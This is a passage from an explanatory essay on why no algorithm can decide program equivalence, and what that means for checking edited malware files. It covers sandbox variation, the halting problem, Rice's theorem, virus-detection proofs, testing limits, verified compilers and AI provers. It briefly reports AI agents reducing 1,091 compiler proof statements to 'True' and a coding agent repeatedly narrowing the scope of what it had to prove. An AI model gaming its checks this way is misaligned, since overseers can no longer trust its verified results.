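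Much of this variation is harmless. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (2017) lists as sources the clock, the number that the operating system gives each running program, random numbers and identifiers assigned by a database. *DiVM* (2017) names the order in which threads run as a major source. *Neurlux* (2019) found that two sandboxes recorded different numbers of file actions, and even different file paths, when they ran identical files. The reports also depended on how long each program was allowed to run.

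In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues measured this variation in 7.6 million recordings from 5.4 million Windows computers, made during ordinary use in 2018. For each program, they compared recordings from different machines within a week and calculated the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the number of actions. The median gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. An average recording contained about 150 actions. The malware had already got past an antivirus product's static checks, and the data covered only programs that ended normally, so other malware may vary more or less.

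Some of the causes were easy to identify. One worm performed extra actions only when it ran without administrator rights on a particular version of Windows. A cryptocurrency miner stopped creating certain files after 18 January 2018. Anyone who recorded the original before that date and an edited copy afterwards would have seen a difference that the edit did not cause.

Avllazagaj and colleagues also report how many files a Windows piracy tool created in each of 62 recordings. It created four files in 52 recordings, two files in six, and between 17 and 20 in the other four. Two recordings chosen at random have different counts 29% of the time, although the program is the same. Comparing one recording of an original with one of an edited copy could therefore suggest damage where there is none. It could also miss real damage if the original happened to do very little on that run.

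A fair comparison needs several recordings of the original program, to show how much its behaviour varies without any edit, and several of the edited version. If an action occurs in 10% of independent runs, ten recordings will miss it about 35% of the time, and a tester needs 29 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that file names from three machines were enough to cover 90% of a program's recordings on average, and that using more than four recordings added little. But they were looking for common features by which to recognise a program, whereas someone trying to show that an edit has changed nothing must also check rare actions.

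Even with unlimited recordings, whether two programs behave the same would depend on the definition used. Suppose an edit makes the die program roll 4 every time. The edited program never does anything the original could not do, so it passes under the rule that lets a compiler choose among several permitted behaviours. It fails if both versions must have the same set of possible results. If the edit instead makes the program roll 4 nine times in ten, with all six numbers still possible, it passes even that stricter comparison, and only a comparison of frequencies would reveal the change.

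Asghar and colleagues treat random choices as part of the input, so both versions of a program receive the same random numbers. This makes runs repeatable, but the comparison can be too strict. For example, if an edit to a die-rolling program turns every 1 into a 6, every 2 into a 5 and so on, every roll differs between the two versions even though the die is still fair.

### When only the harmful effect has to survive

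An attacker has little reason to require that an edited program match the original on every input. Asghar and colleagues call an altered program useful if it matches the original on a target set of inputs, even if it does nothing malicious on others. Ransomware could lose its progress display, or crash after encrypting the last file, and still serve its purpose. But if the edited version no longer keeps the key that restores the files, the attacker has nothing to sell, even though the files are still encrypted.

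Exact equivalence can even be a disadvantage for the attacker. Asghar and colleagues prove that if alterations preserve every output, some detector can use those outputs to classify the altered programs as accurately as it classified the originals. The proof assumes that a manageable number of inputs can distinguish the programs in the collection whose outputs differ. An attacker who needs only the harmful effect can change other outputs.

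The weaker requirement is also easier for the attacker to test, because a single run can prove that an effect occurs at least once, while no number of successful runs can prove that two programs agree on infinitely many inputs. But the effect also has to occur on victims' computers, whose Windows versions, files and settings vary, and the attacker can't try them all. A run without the effect also doesn't prove that the edit destroyed it, because the effect might appear later or on another machine.

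The requirement is weaker than full equivalence, but it is still undecidable. A computer can check whether two programs agree on a fixed set of tests with time limits by running them all, but an effect, harmful or harmless, may come after any amount of running time. For example, suppose a backup program is only required to copy a folder, and an edit inserts a calculation that must finish before copying begins. Deciding whether the edited program still makes the backup means deciding whether the calculation ever stops, and no algorithm can do that for every calculation. Ignoring changes to the program's menus and progress bar makes more edits acceptable, but it does not make the requirement decidable.

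## Why no algorithm can decide whether two programs behave the same

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Deciding whether the calculation inserted into the backup program stops is one case of it. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm always finishes and always gives the right answer. The halting problem is undecidable, and so is program equivalence, because an algorithm that could tell whether any two programs behave the same could be used to solve the halting problem.

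### The halting problem

In many cases, it is easy to tell whether a program will stop. The six-byte function that returns 5 stops after two instructions, and an instruction that jumps back to itself runs forever. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), Evans describes two obvious general methods and why they fail. One is to run the program and wait. If it stops, the answer is yes, but a program that is still running after a million steps might stop at step 1,000,001, and the same problem arises with any other limit.

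The other method is to watch for a repeated state (the complete contents of memory and the next instruction). A deterministic program that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever. But if memory is unlimited, a program can also run forever without repeating a state, for example by counting upwards and storing ever larger numbers.

The failure of two methods does not rule out a third. To cover every possible method, the usual proof assumes that one of them works and derives a contradiction. It relies on the fact that programs are data, so one program can take another as its input, or even a copy of itself. There is nothing exotic about this, since a C compiler written in C can compile its own source code. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

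1. Suppose that an algorithm H always finishes and correctly determines whether any program p stops on any input x.
2. Write a program R that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is p's own text.
3. If H returns "yes", R goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", R stops at once.
4. Run R on its own text. If H returns "yes, R stops on this input", R loops forever. If H returns "no", R stops.

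H gives the wrong answer about R in both cases. Anyone who had H could write R, so H cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which textbooks usually credit with the result. Turing's machines run forever by design, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, partly because the printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

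### From stopping to equivalence

A reduction shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another. The reduction here shows that an algorithm for deciding whether two programs behave the same would also solve the halting problem.

Let P be any program that stops on at least one input, such as the adding program. Let M be any program at all, and w any input for M. From these, build a program Q that works in two stages:

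1. Q runs M on w and discards anything that M outputs.
2. If M stops, Q treats its own input exactly as P would.

If M stops on w, Q gives the same output as P on every input, after a delay. If M never stops on w, Q never reaches its second stage, so given 3 and 4, P outputs 7 and Q outputs nothing. Q and P are therefore equivalent exactly when M stops on w.

Suppose an algorithm could decide equivalence for every pair of programs. To find out whether M stops on w, someone could write Q and use the algorithm to check whether it is equivalent to P. Writing Q always takes a finite time, because it requires only joining the code of M, the input w and the code of P into one file, without running M. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair.

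M might also save files or contact a server while it runs, which would distinguish Q from P under a definition that compares all observable actions. Evans handles a similar problem by redirecting all of a program's file changes to a temporary copy, which the computer later deletes. Containing all of M's actions in this way extends the proof to the stricter definition, provided that running time does not count as behaviour.

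The proof also works for partial equivalence, but not under the loosest rule from the previous section, under which a Q that never stops is equivalent to any program. This might suggest that equivalence is decidable for programs that always stop.

### Two programs that always stop

A different pair of programs shows that equivalence is undecidable even when both programs stop on every input. Let P output 0 on every input. Let Q take a whole number n, run M on w for at most n steps, and output 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Both P and Q always stop, because Q never runs M for more than n steps.

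If M never stops on w, Q always outputs 0, just like P. If M stops after k steps, Q outputs 1 for every n from k upwards. The two programs are therefore equivalent exactly when M never stops on w. So an algorithm that could decide equivalence would solve the halting problem, even if it worked only on programs that always stop.

Suppose, for example, that M looks for four positive whole numbers whose fifth powers add up to another fifth power, and stops if it finds them. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that no such numbers exist, so Euler would have expected P and Q to be equivalent. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

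27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

M therefore stops, and the programs are not equivalent. If M tries combinations in order of their largest number, it goes through more than 13 million before it reaches this one. A tester who had compared P and Q on the first ten million values of n would have seen 0 from both every time.

If two programs always stop, a computer can search for a difference between them by running both on 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. The search will eventually find a difference if one exists. Otherwise, it goes on forever, and the tester can never conclude from it that the programs are equivalent.

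Any procedure that never wrongly confirms that two programs are equivalent must leave some equivalent pairs unconfirmed. Suppose a procedure eventually confirmed every equivalent pair and never confirmed a pair that differed. A computer could alternate between steps of this procedure and steps of the search for differences. For any two programs that always stop, either the search or the procedure would eventually finish, which would settle whether the programs are equivalent. No algorithm can do this for every such pair, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

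For the same reason, there is no general formula for how many tests are enough. If an algorithm could calculate, for any two programs that always stop, how many inputs would expose any difference between them, running that many tests would decide whether the programs are equivalent. For any formula a tester uses, such as one based on file length, some pair of programs will pass all the tests and still differ on a later input.

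When programs may run forever, a difference between them can be impossible to confirm. In the earlier example with the adding program, P outputs 7 for 3 and 4, while Q outputs nothing if M never stops. A tester who sets a time limit of a year and sees no output from Q can't tell whether it would have appeared a minute later.

### Rice's theorem

H. G. Rice proved a much more general result. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states it as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". The classes are collections of sets of numbers, and "completely recursive" roughly means decidable. Computer scientists now usually state the theorem in terms of programs.

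Every program computes a partial function, which gives an output for each input on which the program stops and nothing for the others. Let S be a property of programs that meets two conditions:

- **It depends only on the function.** If two programs compute the same partial function, either both have S or neither does.
- **It is non-trivial.** At least one program has S and at least one does not.

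According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether it has S.

The proof works like the one with the adding program. Let N be a program that never stops on any input, and suppose that N lacks S. (If N has S, the argument applies to the opposite property, and an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Let B be a program that has S. For any M and w, we can build a program T that runs M on w, discards M's output and then acts as B. If M stops on w, T computes the same function as B, so it has S. If M never stops, T computes the same function as N, so it lacks S. An algorithm for deciding S would therefore solve the halting problem.

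For any original program P₀, the property "computes the same function as P₀" depends only on the function a program computes. It is also non-trivial, since P₀ has it and any program that computes a different function lacks it. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every possible edited version, whether it still computes the same function as P₀. This holds however well an analyst understands P₀, and even if P₀ only prints 0.

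| Question about a program | Can an algorithm decide it for every program? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it output 7 for the input 3 and 4? | No | Rice's theorem |
| Does it compute the same function as the adding program? | No | Rice's theorem |
| Does its file contain the byte C3? | Yes | The algorithm reads the file |
| Does it stop within 1,000 steps on the input 3 and 4? | Yes | The algorithm runs it for 1,000 steps |
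| Does it ever save a file on the input 3 and 4? | No | Reduction from the halting problem |

The theorem doesn't cover the questions about the byte C3 and the 1,000 steps, because two programs can compute the same function when only one contains that byte or finishes that quickly. It also doesn't directly cover the question about saving a file, because saving a file is an action and not part of the output. But a program that runs M on w, with M's own actions contained, and then saves a file will save it if and only if M stops.

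In *Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification*, Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues (2025) prove that detecting malware is also undecidable. They define malware as a program that performs at least one action from a fixed list when it runs. They note that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a definition based on actions, so their proof uses the halting problem instead. They then extend the result to sequences of actions, which is more realistic because each action in a harmful sequence may be legitimate by itself.

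### Proofs about detecting viruses

Research on undecidability and malware began with Fred Cohen's work on computer viruses in the 1980s. Cohen defined a virus as a program that copies itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs. The definition does not mention harm, so by Cohen's account even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus.

Cohen argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no detector can tell every virus from every other program. For any proposed detector, Cohen imagined a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the result is "not a virus", and doesn't spread otherwise, so the detector is wrong either way. The argument has the same form as the halting proof, with spreading in place of stopping.

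Selçuk, Orhan and Batur report in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in this argument in 1991. If the detector is itself a virus, a program that runs it also spreads, so the answer "virus" is correct. Cohen had already published a more formal proof in 1989, which reduces the halting problem to virus detection. Evans gives an informal version of such a reduction. It takes an arbitrary program, redirects its changes to files, and joins it to code that spreads, so that the combined program acts as a virus exactly when the arbitrary program stops.

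Cohen also argued directly that equivalence is undecidable. Suppose that an algorithm could decide whether any two programs are equivalent. Cohen described two programs, P1 and P2, that both run this algorithm on the pair and differ only in how they respond to the result. The algorithm is wrong either way, because P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0 if it returns "equivalent", and neither prints anything if it returns "different". Unlike the reductions, this argument is open to the objection that ordinary programs don't contain the tool that someone will use to compare them. In the reductions, Q contains only M, w and, in the delayed version, P.

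Cohen's result about viruses left open the possibility that every individual virus has its own perfect detector. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved that this isn't always true if the detector must also avoid every false alarm. They described a theoretical virus with an unlimited number of forms. For every possible detector, at least one of these forms contains a copy of that detector and spreads only if the copy classifies it as harmless. So no detector can classify all the forms correctly, even if its designers have completely analysed a sample. If a virus had a finite number of forms, a detector could identify them all from a list.

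Cohen proved that every detector gets some virus wrong, though the virus may differ from one detector to another, whereas Chess and White proved that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong. Their proof allows the detector to give either answer for other viruses, but requires it to clear every program that does not spread. Chess and White thought that this requirement mattered little in practice. A real product could flag everything built to the same plan as their virus, including versions that never spread, and nobody would mind false alarms about programs that no one has on their computer.

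Virus detection and program equivalence are different problems, though both are undecidable. A virus detector checks one program for one property, while an equivalence checker compares two programs. Cohen used viruses for P1 and P2, and observed that both can spread even if they print different things. A detector could therefore correctly classify both as viruses without determining whether they are equivalent. Proof that an edited file is equivalent to its original also doesn't show whether either is harmful. A detector that flags an altered malware file doesn't need to determine whether the edit broke it, although the attacker needs to know.

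### The objection that real computers have finite memory

All these proofs assume that a program can use as much memory as it needs. Real computers have a fixed amount, which makes the halting problem decidable in principle, as both Evans and Liagkou et al. acknowledge. A computer with b bits of memory, including the processor's registers, has 2^b possible states. If a deterministic program receives no new input while it runs and has not stopped after 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop.

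Equivalence becomes decidable for the same reason. Only finitely many inputs fit in the memory, so a computer could run both programs on each one for up to 2^b steps and compare the results.

The number of steps makes this method useless in practice. One kibibyte is 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits, so it has 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had carried out a billion billion steps every second since the universe began would have completed fewer than 10^36. Evans's example, a very cheap computer with 16 kilobytes, has 2^131,072 states, a number with 39,457 digits (the essay mistakenly gives 81). The obstacle is time rather than storage, because a counter up to 2^8192 needs only about one more kibibyte.

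Such an answer also applies to only one memory size. Two programs may behave identically on a small machine because both run out of memory before reaching the point where they differ. The difference could appear on a larger machine.

The objection is therefore logically correct, but it does not supply a usable general method. Still, a problem with a huge number of states can sometimes be solved. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) describes how engineers check computer hardware for states that a design should never reach. In the early 1980s, their software examined states one by one and could handle about 100,000. Later methods processed large sets of states at once, and by 2013 the best of them could handle some designs with around 5,000 one-bit storage elements, which have 2^5000 (about 10^1505) possible states. These methods depend on regularities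 in the design, so they may succeed on one design and fail on another of the same size.

### Programs with limited time or memory

Bueno and colleagues studied how limits on memory and time affect the problem of deciding whether malware unpacks itself. They define unpacking as executing bytes that began as data or overwriting the program's own instructions. With unlimited memory, the problem is undecidable. They prove this by modifying an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so that it unpacks exactly when the program it is running stops.

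They then limited the memory to a known amount for each input size and set a maximum input length. This made the question decidable, because a computer can count the possible states. They estimated that this method would take many orders of magnitude longer than the lifetime of the universe on real computers.

Finally, they asked whether any input makes a program unpack within t steps, which is an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody has found a method that quickly solves every case. A quick method for one NP-complete problem would give quick methods for all of them. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

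Satisfiability is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Bueno and colleagues connected this problem to unpacking with a program that reads a combination of values and unpacks only if they satisfy the formula. The same idea works for equivalence. Let P always output 0, and let Q read a combination of values and output 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Both programs finish quickly on every input, and they are equivalent exactly when no combination satisfies the formula.

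With 60 variables there are 2^60 combinations, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Each extra variable doubles the time. If somebody finds a combination that works, running each program once on it confirms that they differ. Proving that none works may take far more work. Differences are therefore easier to confirm than equivalence even when every program finishes quickly, although equivalence can be confirmed here given enough time. Specialised software often avoids trying every combination, but no known method is quick for every formula.

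Spinellis's *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003) shows that this difficulty applies even to a known virus of limited length, if it changes as it copies itself. In the proof, each copy tests the next combination of values for a formula, and deciding whether a particular file could be one of the virus's descendants amounts to deciding whether the formula has a solution. Spinellis adds that a detector could flag every file with the same general structure, which would raise some false alarms but take time proportional only to the length of the file.

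Selçuk and colleagues also cite a 2008 paper by Jean-Marie Borello and Ludovic Mé on deciding whether one program is a rewritten variant of another. This problem is decidable and NP-complete for the kind of rewriting the paper considers. Restricting the permitted edits can therefore make a comparison decidable, as can restricting time or memory.

### No method for every pair, but answers for many pairs

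Equivalence is undecidable, which means that every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer for some pair of programs. That pair can differ from one algorithm to another, and no single pair defeats them all. Any two programs are either equivalent or not, so either an algorithm that always outputs "equivalent" or one that always outputs "different" is right about them. Neither algorithm is useful to someone who doesn't already know the answer, but because one of them must be right, a single pair can't be undecidable, and only a problem with infinitely many cases can be.

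Every detector fails on Chess and White's virus, which has infinitely many forms. Each form is a separate case, and no single form defeats every detector, so the virus is not an exception.

Correcting an algorithm's mistakes one at a time cannot repair it either. A programmer who finds a pair that the algorithm gets wrong can add the right answer to a list of exceptions, but this creates a new algorithm. The proof also applies to the new algorithm, which therefore fails on some other pair.

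Many pairs of programs are still easy to compare. Running them once distinguishes the six-byte function from the version that returns 6, and swapping 89 C8 for its alternative encoding, 8B C1, normally doesn't change the program's behavior. Formal proofs can settle whether many less obvious pairs behave the same.

A practical tool for an undecidable problem must run forever on some inputs, make mistakes, or sometimes return "don't know". Selçuk and colleagues describe a 2005 malware detector, by Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues, that looks for patterns of behaviour, such as sending mass email, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". Finding every program that matches such a pattern is undecidable, yet the detector recognised all 14 variants of two families of email worm in its creators' test. It missed all seven variants of a third family, but only because the prototype could not properly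 handle calls to a Visual Basic library.

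## When a particular edit can be shown to be safe

The undecidability of equivalence suggests a short argument that altered malware can never be reliable:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent.
2. An attacker who edits a malware file must know that the new version is equivalent to the original.
3. An attacker can therefore never be sure that an edited file works.

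The claim about algorithms is true, as proved in the previous section. The claim about what an attacker must know is too strong, because malware can still do harm without its progress bar, and an attacker may settle for a file that probably works. But even if the attacker did need the edited file to behave exactly like the original, the conclusion would not follow.

### Choosing the edit

The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but an attacker needs to compare only one pair, the original and the edited version, and chooses the edit.

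Someone editing a program can start with a reason why a particular change is harmless and then make that change, while a general equivalence checker must handle any two programs it is given. For example, a calculation could be inserted into the backup program before the copying begins. No algorithm can determine, for every possible calculation, whether it stops. But code that only counts from 1 to 1,000 does stop, and the backup then goes ahead.

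A programmer can prove an edit safe without understanding the program. In 1965, for example, nobody knew whether a search for four fifth powers that add up to another fifth power would ever end. Suppose a program for this search multiplied a number by 2, and a programmer changed it to add the number to itself instead. Either both versions would stop or both would run forever, and the programmer could have proved this without knowing which.

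Ordinary software development depends on such edits, because compilers rewrite programs to make them faster. Engineers can test the rewritten program, prove that a kind of rewrite is safe under certain conditions, or use software to compare the program before and after each rewrite.

### How far testing goes

Suppose a programmer replaces x*2 with x+x in a function that takes one 32-bit whole number. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A computer that runs a billion tests a second can try them all in just over four seconds. If the function depends on nothing else, the result is as conclusive as a proof.

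The adding program takes two such numbers, so trying all 2^64 pairs at that speed would take the 585 years mentioned earlier. Adding a third number would raise this to 2.5 trillion years.

Dijkstra (1970) made the same calculation in *Notes on Structured Programming* for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying all 2^54 combinations would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion tests a second, it would take about seven months, but programs now routinely handle wider numbers and more of them.

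Testers therefore try a sample, and a week at a billion tests a second covers about one pair in 30,000. Whether that is enough depends on how common the failures are. If an edited adding program fails whenever its two numbers are equal, random tests will find a failure after about four seconds on average. If it fails for only a single pair, a week of random tests has about one chance in 30,000 of finding it.

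Whole programs take much longer to test than small functions. A sandbox that needs two minutes per run can complete 5,040 runs in a week. If all of them succeed, and the test conditions are a fair sample of real use, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails less than about 0.06% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't prove that the edited program is equivalent to the original.

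Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", at least when the tester doesn't look inside the program. The remedy was to examine the code, which some tools do to choose better tests. Selçuk and colleagues describe one such tool, MineSweeper, which David Brumley and colleagues built to find malware behaviour that appears only on a certain date or after a certain command. It follows different paths through the code, expresses the condition for each path as a formula, and uses a solver to look for an input that meets the condition. It took between 2 and 28 minutes to find the trigger in each real sample its creators tried.

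### Doubling a number without multiplying

Reading the code also lets us prove that x*2 and x+x agree without running either. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, w, and when a result is too large they often keep only its remainder after division by 2^w, which is called wrapping. Since 2x and x + x are the same whole number, they leave the same remainder for every x and every ordinary width. With 8 bits, for example, doubling 200 gives 400, and both versions return 400 − 256 = 144.

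It also depends on conditions that are easy to overlook:

| Situation | x*2 | x+x | Is the replacement safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers that wrap, x = 200 | 144 | 144 | Yes |
| x stands for "ask the user for a number", and the user types 3, then 4 | 6 | 7 | No |
| Signed 32-bit numbers in C, x = 2,000,000,000 | Undefined | Undefined | Yes |
| The multiplication wraps but overflow in the addition is undefined, x = 2,000,000,000 | −294,967,296 | Undefined | No |

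In the second row, the new version reads input twice. The same problem arises if another thread can change x between the two reads of x.

The last two rows concern overflow, which occurs when a result does not fit in the space allotted to it. C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may handle it in whatever way is convenient. *Alive2 Part 1*, an introduction to a tool for checking compilers, explains that a translation may replace an undefined result with a wrapped one, but not the reverse. The reverse could break a program that relies on the wrapped result.

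A stranger exception arises in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate language and improves it there before producing machine code. That language has a special value, "undef", which mostly represents memory the program has not yet filled. According to LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour, each use of an undef value may produce a different number. If x is undef, x*2 is still always even, but x+x might be 1 + 0, which is odd. Replacing x*2 with x+x is therefore wrong unless the compiler knows that x is not undef. An instruction named "freeze" can fix the problem by choosing one number for every later use.

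*Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) proposes changes that would let LLVM remove undef entirely. It reports that a checking tool finds 136 incorrect translations when run on LLVM's own test suite, 25 of which are incorrect only because undef exists. Compiler specialists wrote these translations, so even an expert's intuition that an edit is obviously harmless is weak evidence that it is safe.

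### Proving a kind of change once

A verified compiler comes with a proof that its translations preserve behaviour. The best-known is CompCert, a C compiler that translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own proof. Leroy described its back end in the paper on observable behaviour cited earlier.

The proof for a pass defines when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. For the doubling example, two states might match if every variable has the same value in both. The proof then shows that the two programs start in matching states, and that from any matching states they move to matching states again, performing the same observable actions. The programs therefore continue to match however long they run. The proofs for all the passes combine into a theorem about the whole translation: if the original program never does anything undefined, the compiled program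 behaves only in ways the original could have.

This does not conflict with undecidability, because the compiler produces only pairs of programs that the theorem covers and never has to decide whether two programs supplied by someone else behave the same. When a rewrite is safe only under certain conditions, the compiler can skip it unless it can prove that they hold. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever reach a given line, so a compiler deletes a line only if a limited analysis proves that it is unreachable, and some unreachable lines stay in. The theorem also covers only successful translations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

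Such proofs used to take years. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work and 42,000 lines in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In 2026 one expert directed a team of AI agents that moved a much larger version to another proof assistant, Lean, in about six weeks. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents completed all 4,908 required proofs. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction.

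The project also shows that a checked proof can mislead. The agents first translated the statements to be proved, and an early audit found that they had reduced 1,091 of them to "True". Lean would have accepted proofs of these statements, because "True" is trivially provable, but the proofs would have established nothing about the compiler. Somebody still has to check that a theorem expresses what its users care about. The final theorem also covers compilation only as far as assembly language, not the assembler and linker that turn that text into an executable file. Edits to a finished file raise further problems because compilation discards information that the proofs use.

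### Checking one change at a time

Translation validation checks each changed program instead of proving that the tool making the changes is always correct. A validator compares the versions before and after a change and returns "yes" if it finds a proof that the change is safe, "no" if it finds an input on which the new version breaks the rules, and "unknown" if it finds neither within its limits. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes an early demonstration that checked one program a compiler had translated from the language Signal into C. Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy later proved two validators correct and built them into CompCert, so that the verified compiler could safely use an unproved optimisation.

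Alive2, the tool that found the 136 incorrect translations, does this for LLVM. It turns both versions of a function into logical formulas and has a solver search for an input on which the new version is wrong. The method is automatic and often takes less than a second, but it handles only one number width at a time and checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. It can also run out of time on difficult arithmetic.

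*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses these limits with a system called Trivet. Trivet prompts a language model for a proof that the change is correct and, at the same time, for an input that would show it to be wrong. Lean checks whatever the model produces, so a bad answer wastes time but can't lead to a false verdict.

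One of their examples replaces a loop with a single division. The original divides n by a, then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new version divides n by a×b. With n = 47, a = 2 and b = 5, the loop starts from 23 and goes through 18, 13 and 8 to 3, which makes four subtractions, and 47 divided by 10 is also 4 after rounding down. To prove that this always works, the model had to find a quantity that the loop never changes. Here it is the number of subtractions already made plus the number still to come:

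q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a×b)⌋,

where q is the count so far, x is the number that remains, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the example the left side goes 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 3 + 1, 4 + 0. If one repetition cannot alter the total, no number of repetitions can, so the proof covers loops of any length.

Trivet proved 74 of 148 changes correct and 73 incorrect, and left one incorrect change unresolved. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 correct changes that had fixed widths and no loops, and ran out of time after two hours on each of the other ten. Liao and colleagues had deliberately made half of those 30 hard for solvers, so the comparison does not show how often Alive2 fails in normal use. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the 15 easier changes, while Trivet took a median of nearly eight minutes. Trivet does not yet cover memory operations or floating-point numbers, and it handles only one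 simple form of loop.

Alive2 failed to verify one fact that has a very short proof. If x and y are whole numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. With 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 pairs to consider. Alive2 had not finished after two hours, while Trivet needed under six minutes. The problem is decidable because it has finitely many inputs, but it was too large for a method that could not use the algebra.

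Checking each result usually takes less development work than proving that the method is always correct. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had an AI coding agent build three compiler optimisations both ways. For the optimisation that removes unreachable code, the agent spent 18 minutes on the version whose results a checker would examine and almost six hours on the version with a general proof. Across all three optimisations, the proved versions took roughly ten times the effort, or about four times counting improvements to the checker. The agent also kept trying to reduce the scope of the optimisations it had to prove, to make its task easier. However, a checker has to run after every compilation, which a general proof avoids, and in these experiments the checker took longer to run than the optimisations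 themselves.

Validators also find errors that have gone unnoticed through years of use. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) compared LLVM's intermediate code with the ARM machine code LLVM produced from it and found 45 previously unknown bugs.

### Language models as judges and as provers

A language model can also read two programs and judge whether they are equivalent, but in 2025 such judgements were not very reliable. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right on 78.0%. The top scores in the two hardest categories were 62.3% and 68.8%. Models tended to call programs different when their structure differed a lot, even if they behaved the same. Some of the benchmark's labels are also uncertain,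 because it treats two solutions to a programming-contest problem as equivalent if the contest's judging system accepted both.

A right answer may also rest on a wrong argument. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked newer models whether a program that draws a fractal pixel by pixel is equivalent to an optimised version of it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly answered that it is, but its argument included the false claim that two variables always have the same values in both programs between pixels. One program resets them at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next, so at one point they are (0, 0) in the former and (5, 0) in the latter. When asked for a proof in a format that software could check, the same model found the correct relation between the two programs.

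On 200 pairs of programs in two small invented languages, the checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs that five models wrote without help. When the models could see the checker's feedback and revise, the figure rose to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. All 200 pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have judged every one correctly, and only the proofs can show whether a model understood them. The models could leave steps unproved for a solver to confirm. On 146 tasks where both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna succeeded, GPT-6.1-Sol relied on such steps for about 7% of the programs' statements and GPT-6-Luna for about 77%. The weakest prover, Qwen3.8-27B, correctly predicted both programs' outputs on over 90% of the pairs, so a model that can follow one run of a program can't necessarily reason about all possible runs.

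Larger proofs are also becoming faster to produce. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how a coding assistant, under human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one pass of a verified compiler in days. Experts had needed months for a closely related proof.

### Why better provers leave the limit in place

A language model running on a computer is an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. A model combined with a proof assistant has a separate limit, which comes from the proofs.

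Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows fixed rules, so a computer could in principle go through all possible texts in order of length and have Lean check each one. If every equivalent pair of programs that always stop had a proof in Lean, this search would eventually confirm every such pair. The previous section showed that no procedure can do that without also confirming some pair that differs. So if Lean never proves a falsehood, some equivalent pairs have no proof in Lean.

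Better provers can find in minutes proofs that a blind search would take impractically long to reach, but they cannot help when no proof exists. Mathematicians can make some of the missing proofs possible by adding axioms, but the same argument shows that the enlarged system still lacks others.

Those pairs rarely matter to an editor, because when a validator returns "unknown", a compiler can keep the original code and a person can try a different edit.

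## Why compiled files are hard to edit correctly

Most of the proofs in the previous section concern source code or a compiler's intermediate language, where variables and functions still have names. An executable file lacks much of this information. Anyone who moves code in the file has to correct the affected addresses, but the file doesn't mark which numbers are addresses.

### What compilation discards

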